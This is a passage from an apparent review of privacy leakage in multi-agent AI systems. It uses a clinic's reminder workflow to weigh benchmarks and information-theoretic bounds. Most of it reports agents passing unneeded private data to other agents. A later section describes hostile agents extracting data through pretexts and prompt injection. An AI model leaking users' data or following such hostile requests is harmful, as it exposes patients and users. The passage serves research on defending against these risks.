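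The last problem, temporal validity, concerns permissions that change while the work is under way. The patient might agree to reminders on Monday and withdraw on Wednesday, with a text due the following Monday. A system that checks permission only at the start will send the text anyway. One that checks at each access may have to abandon a half-finished job, and one that checks at the end may do work it has to discard. Expiry times on tokens help less than they seem to, because an agent that makes ten calls a second with a five-minute token could make up to 3,000 calls after someone revokes its permission. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin that favours limiting the number of calls, so that the damage doesn't depend on the agent's speed.

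Tallam derives seven requirements from these problems:

| Requirement | What it would mean at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Agents have their own limited identities | C doesn't use the clinic's general account |
| Delegation is explicit, bounded and auditable | B records that C may confirm this one appointment |
| The system checks authority at every retrieval | The record system checks each of C's requests |
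| The system can limit combinations of data | The vendor may not match reminders from different clients |
| One self-contained trace covers the workflow | A reviewer can follow the booking from the patient to the text |
| The time of checking is a policy decision | The clinic decides whether withdrawn consent cancels a queued text |
| Recovery can follow the data | After a wrongful lookup, the clinic can find every result derived from it |

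These seven requirements cover authority thoroughly, but they are less thorough about a diagnosis that B pastes into a message, which is neither a retrieval nor a delegation. Tallam writes elsewhere that checks belong at every interaction boundary, which would cover the message, but none of the requirements states this explicitly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates authority from information flow more clearly, using one graph for who gave authority to whom and another for where information came from and where it can go. It also finds that limits on combining data remain one of the main unresolved gaps.

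As evidence, Tallam offers three faults from a production platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a user's session failed to attach to a workspace, and the gateway silently fell back to a login with wider access. In another, the software reported success after the same kind of failure, so users wrongly believed they were working in an isolated space. The third was a gap in verifying the software that agents ran on. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the model, but they show how easily competent engineers can widen access by trying to keep a service running.

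### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose B passes parts of its work to k agents, and each message includes the diagnosis with probability q. If the messages are independent, the chance that no agent receives it is (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance per message (q) | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
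| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% |

An error rate that looks tolerable for one handover can therefore be unacceptable for ten when B writes to several agents directly. In a single line of agents, where each can pass on only what it has received, the diagnosis is less likely to reach the far end as the line gets longer. If each handover leaks it 20% of the time, it gets through three in a row only 0.8% of the time.

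The independence assumption is doubtful because B writes all ten messages from the same context, with the same model and probably the same instructions. If a developer told B to forward everything, all ten agents will receive the diagnosis. Suppose B leaks in half of its messages on one job in ten, and never on the other nine. The average is still 5% per message, but the chance of at least one leak among ten messages is about 10%, not 40%. On the jobs where B does leak, about five agents receive the diagnosis. If A knows only the 5% average, the chance of at least one leak in ten messages could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

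*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a version of this formula for passwords and keys that leak between agents with a shared context. The paper argues that dependence strengthens its case, since an agent that repeats a secret makes the next agent more likely to repeat it. But this raises the number of leaks, not the chance of having any, because the first leak has already happened. The paper is still right that adding recipients can't reduce the risk. In its tests, the share of tasks with a leak rose with each added agent, reaching 71.2% with four agents and no defence.

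### What the formal bounds prove

Mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It therefore captures hints about the diagnosis, whereas a count of leaks records only whether each message contains it. If eight diagnoses are equally likely, a message that names the right one carries three bits of information about it, and an unrelated message carries none.

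For leakage along a sequence of agents, Lahjouji and Colaco cite a theorem by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Each of N agents has a secret S and produces an output O from its secret, its public inputs and the previous agent's output. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent of one another, that earlier secrets reach later agents only through the outputs, and that agent i's output carries at most εᵢ of information about its own secret. It then limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

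I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

With an allowance of 0.1 bits per agent, the limit is 3.1 bits for five agents and 102.3 bits for ten. The proof takes the agents' secrets in order and bounds each agent's contribution by its own allowance plus everything its predecessors contributed, so the running total can double at every step. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that the chain amplifies leakage and that the earliest agents matter most.

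This is only an upper limit, however, and the doubling comes from the order of the proof. Start with the last agent's secret, and the same assumptions give

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = Σ I(O_N; Sᵢ | Sᵢ₊₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ Σ εᵢ

The middle step holds because later agents learn about Sᵢ only through Oᵢ, and their own secrets are independent of both. Processing a message can't add information about a secret (the data-processing inequality). The limit is then 0.5 bits for five agents and 1 bit for ten. Leakage still adds up, so a small limit for each agent doesn't guarantee a small total, but under these assumptions the total can't grow exponentially.

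The experiments don't support the stronger claim. With one model on medical questions, measured leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. But this figure averages how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, which the theorem takes as given. It doesn't measure how much the final output reveals about all the secrets. Training the agents to leak less cut the five-agent figure to 0.14, while success on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%. That reduction is useful, but the estimation method approaches the true value from below, so a low estimate doesn't prove that an agent has stayed within its leakage limit.

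The clinic wouldn't meet the assumptions anyway. A and B both hold the patient's diagnosis, so their secrets aren't independent, and if C can query the clinic's records, it has another way to get those secrets. A low average can also hide rare but serious leaks. For example, a message that names one of eight equally likely diagnoses in 1% of cases, and reveals nothing otherwise, leaks only 0.03 bits on average.

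Other bounds depend on the size of the message. *L3M* (2026) describes a private agent that can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a research agent that can search the web but can't read the code. If the only link between them is a message of k bytes, then at most k bytes of information about the code can get out, however much the research agent sends. This protects a large body of code well, but a short secret such as a medical diagnosis can still fit in the message, since the word "epilepsy" takes only eight bytes.

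For a short secret, restricting what the message can depend on helps more. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) considers fixed-form messages that should be determined by the task alone. If an agent departs from the correct message with probability ε, and there are K possible messages, the message reveals at most h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) bits of private information beyond the task, where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the agent departed. With 1,000 possible messages and a 1% error rate, the bound is about 0.18 bits. With no errors, it is zero, and no later agent can extract more by processing the message. At the clinic, though, the task includes the appointment time, so the bound doesn't cover what "Tuesday" reveals.

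*AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the same inequality to two ways of keeping a secret out of an agent's output. If software removes the secret before the model writes anything, the output can reveal no more about the secret than the remaining input does. If a developer leaves the secret in and instructs the model not to mention it, there is generally no such guarantee. (Lahjouji and Colaco leave this paper's benchmark out of their comparison, because they omit any whose provenance they couldn't confirm or whose construction is unclear, but the proposition doesn't depend on it.)

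The clinic could make the booking with one model call and write to C with a separate call that receives only the name, phone number and time. This would keep the diagnosis out of the second call's input.

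## Experiments in which no agent is hostile

If the clinic's developer doesn't separate the two calls, B writes to C with the diagnosis still in its context. The model may then include the diagnosis in the message even though nobody is trying to trick it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested for such leaks by giving agents invented private data and an ordinary task, recording what the agents write, and checking where each private detail went.

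### What agents write to one another

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a case much like the clinic's, found during an audit of healthcare systems. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent, which handled verification, contained the patient's complete medical record.

To measure how common this is, the study used 1,000 scenarios, a quarter each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario gives the agents a "vault" of private fields and lists the ones that the task requires. The median vault holds 29 fields, of which 3 are listed. Two specialists rated every field, and a field was listed only if both considered it at least probably necessary. Five models each did the tasks twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. This produced 4,979 usable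 traces, each of which records both versions of a task.

| Where a field outside the list appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | n/a | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | n/a | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, the user sees fewer leaks, but the system as a whole has more. In 41.7% of traces (62.4% in healthcare), the final output was clean while a message or the shared memory contained forbidden data, so an audit of the output alone would have missed it. El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that the coordinator gets a more structured prompt than the single agent, which might be enough to make its answers shorter. The cleaner output may therefore not come from dividing the work.

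Half of the scenarios contain an attack, but the benign half had almost the same leak rates as the full set: 26.6% for final outputs, 69.3% for messages and 46.4% for memory. This conflicts with one of the paper's own explanations. In a smaller test without attacks, the paper compared four frameworks (the software that runs agents and carries messages between them) and found leaks in only 28% to 35% of cases. It attributes the gap between those rates and 68.8% to the attacks. But benign scenarios leaked just as often, so attacks can't be the reason, and some other difference between the two tests must have halved the rate. It is safer to treat 69% as the result of one set-up than as a general rate for pairs of agents.

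The definition of a leak matters even more, because the benchmark counts any unnecessary field that passes between the coordinator and the worker, which belong to the same system. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish sharing more than the task needs, which breaks a policy, from a breach, in which someone unauthorized gets the data, and acknowledge that they measure the first. They defend this choice by arguing that privacy laws such as the GDPR require data minimisation inside an organisation too, and that every extra copy gives an intruder one more place to look.

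That is a fair reason to count such messages, but the count combines disclosures that a patient would want to distinguish. The benchmark would record a leak whether B told the clinic's own room-booking agent or the messaging vendor about the epilepsy, but only the message to the vendor crosses the trust boundary. So the 68.8% is evidence that models writing to a colleague pass on far more than the colleague needs. It isn't the rate at which data reaches outsiders, and the test can't show whether the same models would have withheld the data if they had known that the worker belonged to another company.

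Leak rates also varied widely between models. Messages between agents leaked data at least once in 28.1% of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. GPT-4o leaked data to users in 17.2% of traces and to other agents in 76.8%. All five models date from 2024 and were already old when the tests ran, between October 2025 and January 2026.

Most of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes. Searching for exact strings and known formats caught only 18% of the leaks in a test set, so the researchers used another language model as a judge. A human expert agreed with 94 of 100 flagged leaks, which is good, but this check doesn't measure how many leaks the judge missed.

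An agent can only pass on data it has, and *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) examines how unnecessary data gets into an agent's context. Its 62 scenarios concern a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can open her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant needs the manager's contact details, but its searches also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

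Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 24% to 40% of final outputs leaked something. When Ngong and colleagues counted violations at every stage, they found at least one in 82% to 94% of scenarios. Most arose either in Emma's own instructions, which said more than necessary, or in what the tools sent back. (The count depends on who is counting. For GPT-4.1, a keyword search found violations in 61% of scenarios and a language-model judge in 92%.)

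These scenarios have no second agent, so the higher range describes what would be in B's context, not what C would receive. It does suggest that the old diagnosis B picked up from the clinic's files is typical. Record systems often return more than an agent asked for, and the agent then has to leave the extra information out of everything it writes.

### Adding an agent that nobody cleared

Both agents in AgentLeak were part of the original plan, so neither is in C's position. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) come closer to testing that position in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. They added agents to the original pair in 485 of the same scenarios and tracked whether one private field in each scenario reached any of the added agents. This tests transitive disclosure, in which data goes properly to one recipient and then to an improper one.

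They compared six topologies, or patterns of who can send messages to whom. These are the results for Qwen3-32B running on a framework called LangGraph, with no attacker:

| Topology | Scenarios in which the field reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Original pair | 0% |
| One coordinator, six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
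| Hierarchy of seven (one agent, then two, then four) | 49.9% |

The figure for the original pair is necessarily zero because it has no added agents. The share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure is a more informative comparison. It stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every topology, so adding agents barely changed how often the field leaked, although it greatly changed who received it.

Ten connected agents did no worse than four. The chance that at least one newcomer got the field was 45.6% with four agents, two of them newcomers, and 44.7% with ten, eight of them newcomers. If leaks were independent, the first figure would imply a chance of about 26% for each newcomer, and a 91% chance that at least one of eight would get the field. The formula for independent leaks would have badly overestimated the risk of the larger group. Either the leaks cluster, so that the field goes to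 every newcomer in some scenarios and to none in others, or the extra agents received few messages.

Ogundoyin and Ikram gave the new agents roles but didn't extend the list of who may see what, so every newcomer was unauthorized from the start, whatever its job. Developers usually add an agent for a purpose, and some purposes require private data. If the clinic added an agent to check insurance, that agent would need the insurance number, but this test would count sharing it as a violation. The 49.9% therefore measures how often data reaches agents that nobody cleared. C is in much the same position from A's point of view, but we can't tell from the figure how many of those disclosures a sensible patient would have objected to.

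The paper also reports that the field reached somebody outside the authorized set in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios. By the paper's own definitions, this should be no higher than the share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure, which was about 61%. The two percentages may have different denominators, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The comparison between topologies doesn't depend on the higher figure.

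#### Models and frameworks

The effect appeared with every model, though its size varied. Across the five larger topologies, the field reached an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 21.4% to 23.5% with Llama-3.3-70B, and 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Only Qwen3-32B leaked distinctly more often in the hierarchy than in the other topologies, so the results do not support calling hierarchies the most dangerous topology.

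Gemini's average was low, but its rates varied widely by type of information. In the hierarchy, it forwarded items such as phone numbers, salaries and dates of birth at most 3.7% of the time, but internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal histories 63.6% of the time. On that evidence, a diagnosis is more likely to leak than an insurance number, because it reads as part of the narrative rather than as an identifier to protect.

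Ogundoyin and Ikram then repeated the topology test on a second framework, AutoGen, with the same Qwen model. The added agents received the field in 20.2% to 37.5% of scenarios, compared with 35.3% to 49.9% on LangGraph. In the hierarchy, which had the highest rate on LangGraph, they received it in only 24.7% of scenarios on AutoGen.

To find out why, they measured how far each newcomer was from the agent that first held the field:

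| Position of the nearest added agent in the hierarchy | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| One handover away | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Two or more handovers away | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, agents pass messages, and the field reaches a distant agent only if each one along the way repeats it. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, however far down the chain they are. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this difference a likely explanation but not necessarily the only one, since the frameworks also schedule agents differently. It fits the earlier calculation, in which a leak becomes rare if it has to survive several handovers in a row, but that calculation doesn't apply when agents share state. A clinic and an outside vendor would normally exchange messages, which gives a patient some protection against leaks to the vendor's subcontractors but none against leaks to the vendor itself,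 which is one handover away.

In a separate test, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios and model on eight frameworks. They recorded nearly 215,000 events, including messages, tool calls and memory operations, and the leak rates fell into two groups. AutoGen had the highest rate at 43.38%, followed by LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI at between 21% and 26%. Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit were all below 0.7%, with Google's lowest at 0.29%. The highest rate was roughly 150 times the lowest, and the gap persisted when the researchers reran the tests with more randomness in the model's output.

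Some of the low rates might reflect agents garbling data rather than withholding it. LlamaIndex reproduced checkable values correctly only 36% of the time, against 87% for AutoGen. But the two groups remained when the researchers counted only exact values, so garbling isn't the main cause. Each framework ran in its native style, with its own way of handing over work, so the test doesn't isolate which feature matters. The test also doesn't support a simple ranking, because AutoGen has the highest rate here but exposed the added agents less often than LangGraph in the topology test.

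### What prompts an agent to share

Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents disclosed private data far more often when another agent asked them to confirm, deny or restate a particular value. These confirmation questions were one of eight types of turn in scripted exchanges of up to 20 turns. Other types included handing over a case, explaining a decision and making small talk. Agents disclosed the protected field in 25.9% of confirmation turns (574 of 2,212), compared with between 0.9% and 2.7% for each of the other types.

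At the clinic, C might ask, "Is this the epilepsy review?" so that it can choose the right message template, and B would say yes to be helpful. C could have guessed this from a detail as innocent as the doctor's name, and B's answer confirms it. The researchers themselves put these questions into the conversations, so the test shows how agents respond to them but not how often agents ask them unprompted.

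Longer conversations gave agents more chances to disclose protected values, but most first disclosures also happened early. Of 311 occasions when an exchange first revealed a protected value in the agents' messages, outputs, logs or files, 188 came in the first three turns.

How much B trusts C might also matter. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 exchanges between a custodian, which holds sensitive information, and a seeker, which needs some of it for a task. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The 19 scenarios range from office work to a Mars colony. In one, a project manager needs the team's total payroll for a budget, and a custodian that adds names and individual salaries shares more than the task requires.

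The over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the custodian's output includes anything beyond the minimum the task requires. On a framework called AgentScope, the averages were:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, because the trust that helps agents work together also makes them share too much. The trend is clear enough, but the experiment's design partly produces it. The trust setting tells the custodian how far to trust the seeker, but it also changes how strictly the custodian refuses requests and how much detail it adds. An agent that refuses less and elaborates more will share more, however much it trusts the other party. A cleaner test would change only the description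 of the relationship and keep the rules about refusing and elaborating the same.

The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust helps agents complete tasks, is weaker still. The paper reports that Llama's task success rose to 0.71 at high trust, from 0.22 and 0.05 in the less trusting conditions. Those numbers are identical to Llama's over-exposure rates, and the paper cites its chart of over-exposure as their source. Because they measure only safety, they can't establish a trade-off between safety and task success.

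The individual results are also noisy. Each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework had only about four exchanges on average, and in several scenarios over-exposure fell as trust rose. In one office scenario, for example, DeepSeek's rate on AutoGen fell from 80% at low trust to 40% at high trust. Even at the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek's average on AutoGen was 38%, over three times its rate on AgentScope, so telling an agent to be wary was evidently not enough on its own to prevent over-exposure.

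The over-exposure rate was 41% for unexpected or urgent requests and 20% for obvious impersonation. Agents seem to be less cautious with a plausible emergency than with a crude lie.

These exchanges have only two parties, the custodian, who corresponds to B, and the seeker, who corresponds to C. There is no A whose terms B might be breaking. So the study bears on B's willingness to share but doesn't test whether trust passes from one agent to the next. If its central result holds up, it still lends some support to Christianson and Harbison's complaint, since B's trust in C would partly determine what happens to A's data.

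*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is enough to tell an agent like B what to keep private, using 200 negotiations among three to seven agents with conflicting interests. In one example, a power company's chief executive, a public official, a solar developer and an environmental campaigner have to agree on a renewable-energy project, and each has facts to keep private. In one condition, the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for revealing them.

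| Model | Private facts leaked, no list | Private facts leaked, with list | Of which leaked in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The last column, like the others, shows a share of all private facts. (In the paper's results, 35.1% is GPT-5's rate without explicit instructions, though the abstract gives it as the rate with them.) The list helped every model slightly, and most of the remaining leaks were hints. For example, an agent that has to conceal a financial interest in a project might say that the project's success would be good for its career.

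Hints are hard to avoid in a negotiation, because the private facts are the reasons for each agent's position. Juneja and colleagues designed it that way, so that an agent that won't explain why it needs a quick deal may not get one. B has no such reason to tell C about the epilepsy. One might therefore expect agents to protect private facts much better when they lose nothing by staying silent.

### Newer models

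Agents do somewhat better when none of them is hostile, but not as well as one might hope. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) presents 265 scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents. Each task is designed to have a correct solution that reveals nothing improper. The tasks include assigning work, arranging meetings and deciding whether a patient is ready to leave hospital. *PiSAs* labels each detail by whether the task needs it and, separately, by which team members may see it.

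These labels make it possible to count two kinds of mistake. An agent can use or pass on a detail that is irrelevant to the task, or a detail that the task requires can reach someone who shouldn't see it. For example, a discharge decision might depend on a physiotherapist's report that the receptionist shouldn't see. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the relevance labels and 80.6% of the access labels, so some are open to dispute, but they are clearer than a single list of forbidden fields.

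Gupta and colleagues compared a single agent that holds everyone's information with two systems in which each user has an agent that holds only that user's information. In one of those systems, every message goes through a coordinator, and in the other the agents write directly to one another. All of them had strong instructions to protect privacy. The table shows the six most recent models, with "separate agents" referring to the system without a coordinator:

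| Model | Improper details shared, single agent | Improper details shared, separate agents | Hidden details reaching the wrong user, separate agents | Tasks solved, single agent | Tasks solved, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 78.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 65.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 70.4% | 58.9% |
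| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 73.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 76.3% | 41.9% |

These percentages aren't comparable with AgentLeak's. They are the share of details that leaked, whereas AgentLeak counted traces with at least one leak, which gives a higher number. But Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a detail as leaked if it got out in any run, so the rate for a single run would be lower. They also measured what an agent gathered before deciding, and some of that might never have appeared in a final answer.

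With those reservations, the newer models look more careful than the 2024 ones, but not reliable. If about one in ten improper details leaks at least once in three attempts, a busy clinic would have regular leaks. Gupta and colleagues also report that between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, but they counted a run as a failure if it either leaked or missed a necessary fact. The 100% is automatic with a single agent, because every user has access to an agent that knows everything.

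All of these models shared fewer improper details when each user had a separate agent, partly because the agents shared less of everything. Claude Fable 5.1 found 98.7% of the necessary facts when one agent held all of them and 67.5% when it had to get them from other agents. An agent that shares nothing never leaks, so a low leak rate means little unless the agents also complete their tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar leak rates, but Fable 5.1's result is more impressive because it solved 71.1% of the tasks and Astra solved 41.9%.

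#### The details most likely to get through

For the clinic, the most useful result is that the leak rate depended on the kind of detail. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts with no connection to the task leaked only 0.2% of the time. Private details attached to something the task required, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague isn't free at ten o'clock, leaked 35.7% of the time. Irrelevant details that looked relevant to the decision leaked most often, at 42.9%.

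So the model was very good at recognising irrelevant information but poor at trimming relevant information. Of the three fields C doesn't need, the home address has nothing to do with a text message, and a model like this would probably omit it. It would be less likely to omit the diagnosis, because that is the reason for the appointment and "Your epilepsy review is on Tuesday at 10:30" is a natural reminder. Gemini's tendency to forward narratives while withholding identifiers is consistent with this.

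Gupta and colleagues found that leaks fell considerably when they supplied a version of each required fact without the private part and marked what was sensitive. They acknowledge that this assumes somebody has already worked out what the agent should leave out. In an open-ended job, working that out is most of the problem. Reminders, though, are standardised enough that a clinic could decide once for all its patients.

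#### Memory as another route

In an experiment with separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a private memory store and all of them a shared one. The share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on the privacy instructions. Under the strictest instructions, the share of improper details in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

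Across all the routes, the share of hidden details that reached the wrong user was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory and 35.6% to 50.0% with it. Someone who monitored only the messages would conclude that memory had improved privacy, because the agents sent fewer messages when they could read what they wanted in the store. AgentLeak's outputs were similarly misleading, since they looked cleaner while the data moved through messages. If the clinic shared a notes file with the vendor's agent to save time, C could find the diagnosis there.

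### Harmless answers that add up

The experiments so far test whether agents pass on a private detail in full. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) instead studies details that no agent has but that someone could deduce from several agents' answers. In its main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. A customer named John has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. Together, the records suggest that he is privately checking himself for heart trouble.

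The study used 119 scenarios of this kind, in which a questioner run by Qwen3-32B tried to extract the answer. The questioner was hostile, unlike the agents in the other studies, but the agents replying to it were honest and each reply looked innocent. When the replying agents considered only their own data, Qwen3-32B prevented the deduction in 31.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1% and GPT-5 in 70.5%. Telling the agents which combinations were sensitive made little difference for any of the three models.

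Having each agent estimate what the questioner already knew and might be after helped much more. Agents then stopped 88.8% to 96.6% of the deductions, but they also became less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate on harmless questions fell from 65.9% to 52.9%. A system in which the agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer did better on harmless questions, at 66.3% to 70.2%, and still stopped 86.5% to 89.9% of the deductions. But pooling between companies would itself disclose information, because the clinic, a pharmacy and a licensing office would have to tell one another what each had told the vendor, and the patient might not want that.

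Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same kind of deduction and found none. They tested whether anyone could work out the protected field from a single message that didn't state it, from two such channels together, or from what two agents had seen between them. Nearly all of the 179,098 cases were pairs of agents. A judge model flagged 550 cases, but the researchers checked each one by hand and rejected them all. They rejected 60, for example, because one of the two agents already had the field word for word.

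The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Patil and colleagues built scenarios whose pieces fit together and gave the questioner a correct plan for collecting them. They tested whether the agents would prevent a deduction that was certainly possible, so their rates don't measure how often the opportunity arises. Ogundoyin and Ikram used scenarios that other people had written for another purpose. The remaining details in those scenarios didn't necessarily imply the protected one, and often they couldn't have, since nobody can deduce an account number from a job title.

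Their finding of zero leaks by deduction is also less conclusive than the number of cases suggests. They combined only two views at a time, so they could have missed a deduction that needs three pieces, like John's. They also checked by hand only what the judge had flagged, which would catch its false alarms but not anything it missed. The result is still useful. In ordinary work on these tasks, the agents mostly leaked information by stating it outright, so a clinic with limited time should deal with that before deduction.

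The vendor that sends reminders for a clinic, a pharmacy and a driving-licence office is closer to Patil's case, since the pieces do fit together, but it is harder to defend against in one respect. Patil's questioner had to ask for each piece, so the other agents could refuse. The vendor receives all three texts as part of its normal work, from clients that have no reason to refuse and cannot see what the others have sent. Lahjouji and Colaco count this kind of combination as one of the two privacy risks with the least protection.

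## Experiments in which one agent is hostile

An honest C takes whatever B sends it. If an attacker controls C, whether through a prompt injection, a break-in or a dishonest owner, C can also ask for more data than a reminder needs and give a false reason, such as needing the patient's home address to include directions in the text message. C's replies also enter B's context, so C can try to steer what B does next. If the attacker controls B instead, it already has all six fields, and the remaining risk is to whatever else A can reach, such as the patient's email and calendar.

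False reasons can look ordinary. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) points out that a message can look benign even when its sender has no authority to make the claim, such as when a student's agent announces a new course deadline. In the paper's only trial of deception, the models refused to lie when asked directly, but an agent relayed a falsehood that its owner had given it as fact. This limited evidence suggests that C's model could be honest and still pass on its owner's lie.

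### Drawing data out in conversation

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested the case in which B is hostile. A user's assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside service agent. The assistant could search the emails, calendar, medical history and financial records of one of 12 invented users. The service agent did its normal job while also trying to extract a private detail (611 attacks) or get the assistant to act against the user's wishes (253 attacks), for example by cancelling an appointment or buying extras. It gave a reason that sounded relevant for every request. GPT-5 judged whether each attack had worked.

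These are the results for travel planning, the one domain for which the paper gives figures for all seven models:

| Model | Private detail disclosed | Hostile action achieved | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
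| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. This is roughly true of disclosure, though part of the reason may be that an assistant that completes less of the plan has fewer occasions to reveal anything. The pattern doesn't hold for harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly all of its plans and rarely did anything harmful, yet it disclosed the private detail more than half the time, so a model that refuses to act for an untrusted agent may still give it private information.

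The attacks worked best on information related to the task. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed 91% to 94% of details that were useful in a general form, 78% to 83% of those that were related but unnecessary, and 58% to 72% of those that were irrelevant. Some disclosures in the first group are mild. For example, the assistant should have said that the user needs a guest room, and it failed if it added that the partner's parents visit monthly from Vancouver. Disclosing irrelevant details is harder to excuse. Medical information came out in 96% of attempts when the outside agent sold insurance and in 50% when it sold houses, presumably because an insurer has a more believable reason to ask, as a clinic's vendor would.

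The study has no condition with an honest service agent, so it can't show how much of the leakage the hostile requests caused. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking the service agent's claims, which probably made the attacks easier. But the attacker wasn't very persistent. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which reuses the test, the software tells the attacker to drop an attack after a few turns if the assistant resists.

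### Distance from the attacker

In a longer chain, other agents may be between the attacker and the data. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured how much protection this gives. In their test, MAMA, four to six agents discuss a harmless question, such as what the identifier on an adoption certificate is for. One agent, the target, has an invented document containing personal details. Another, the attacker, has instructions to gather information as if the task required it. Each agent reads its neighbours' latest replies and writes a new one, for up to ten rounds. The leak rate is the share of personal details that appear in the attacker's final message or that a judge model can infer from it.

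The table gives average leak rates over different positions of the attacker and target:

| Layout | Llama 3.1 70B, 4 agents | Llama 3.1 70B, 5 agents | Llama 3.1 70B, 6 agents | DeepSeek-V3.1, 6 agents | GPT-4o, 6 agents | GPT-4o-mini, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 29.7% | 29.0% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with an outer ring | 25.8% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
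| Star | 24.3% | 22.5% | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 24.4% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 17.5% | 6.8% | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 19.2% | 16.0% | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

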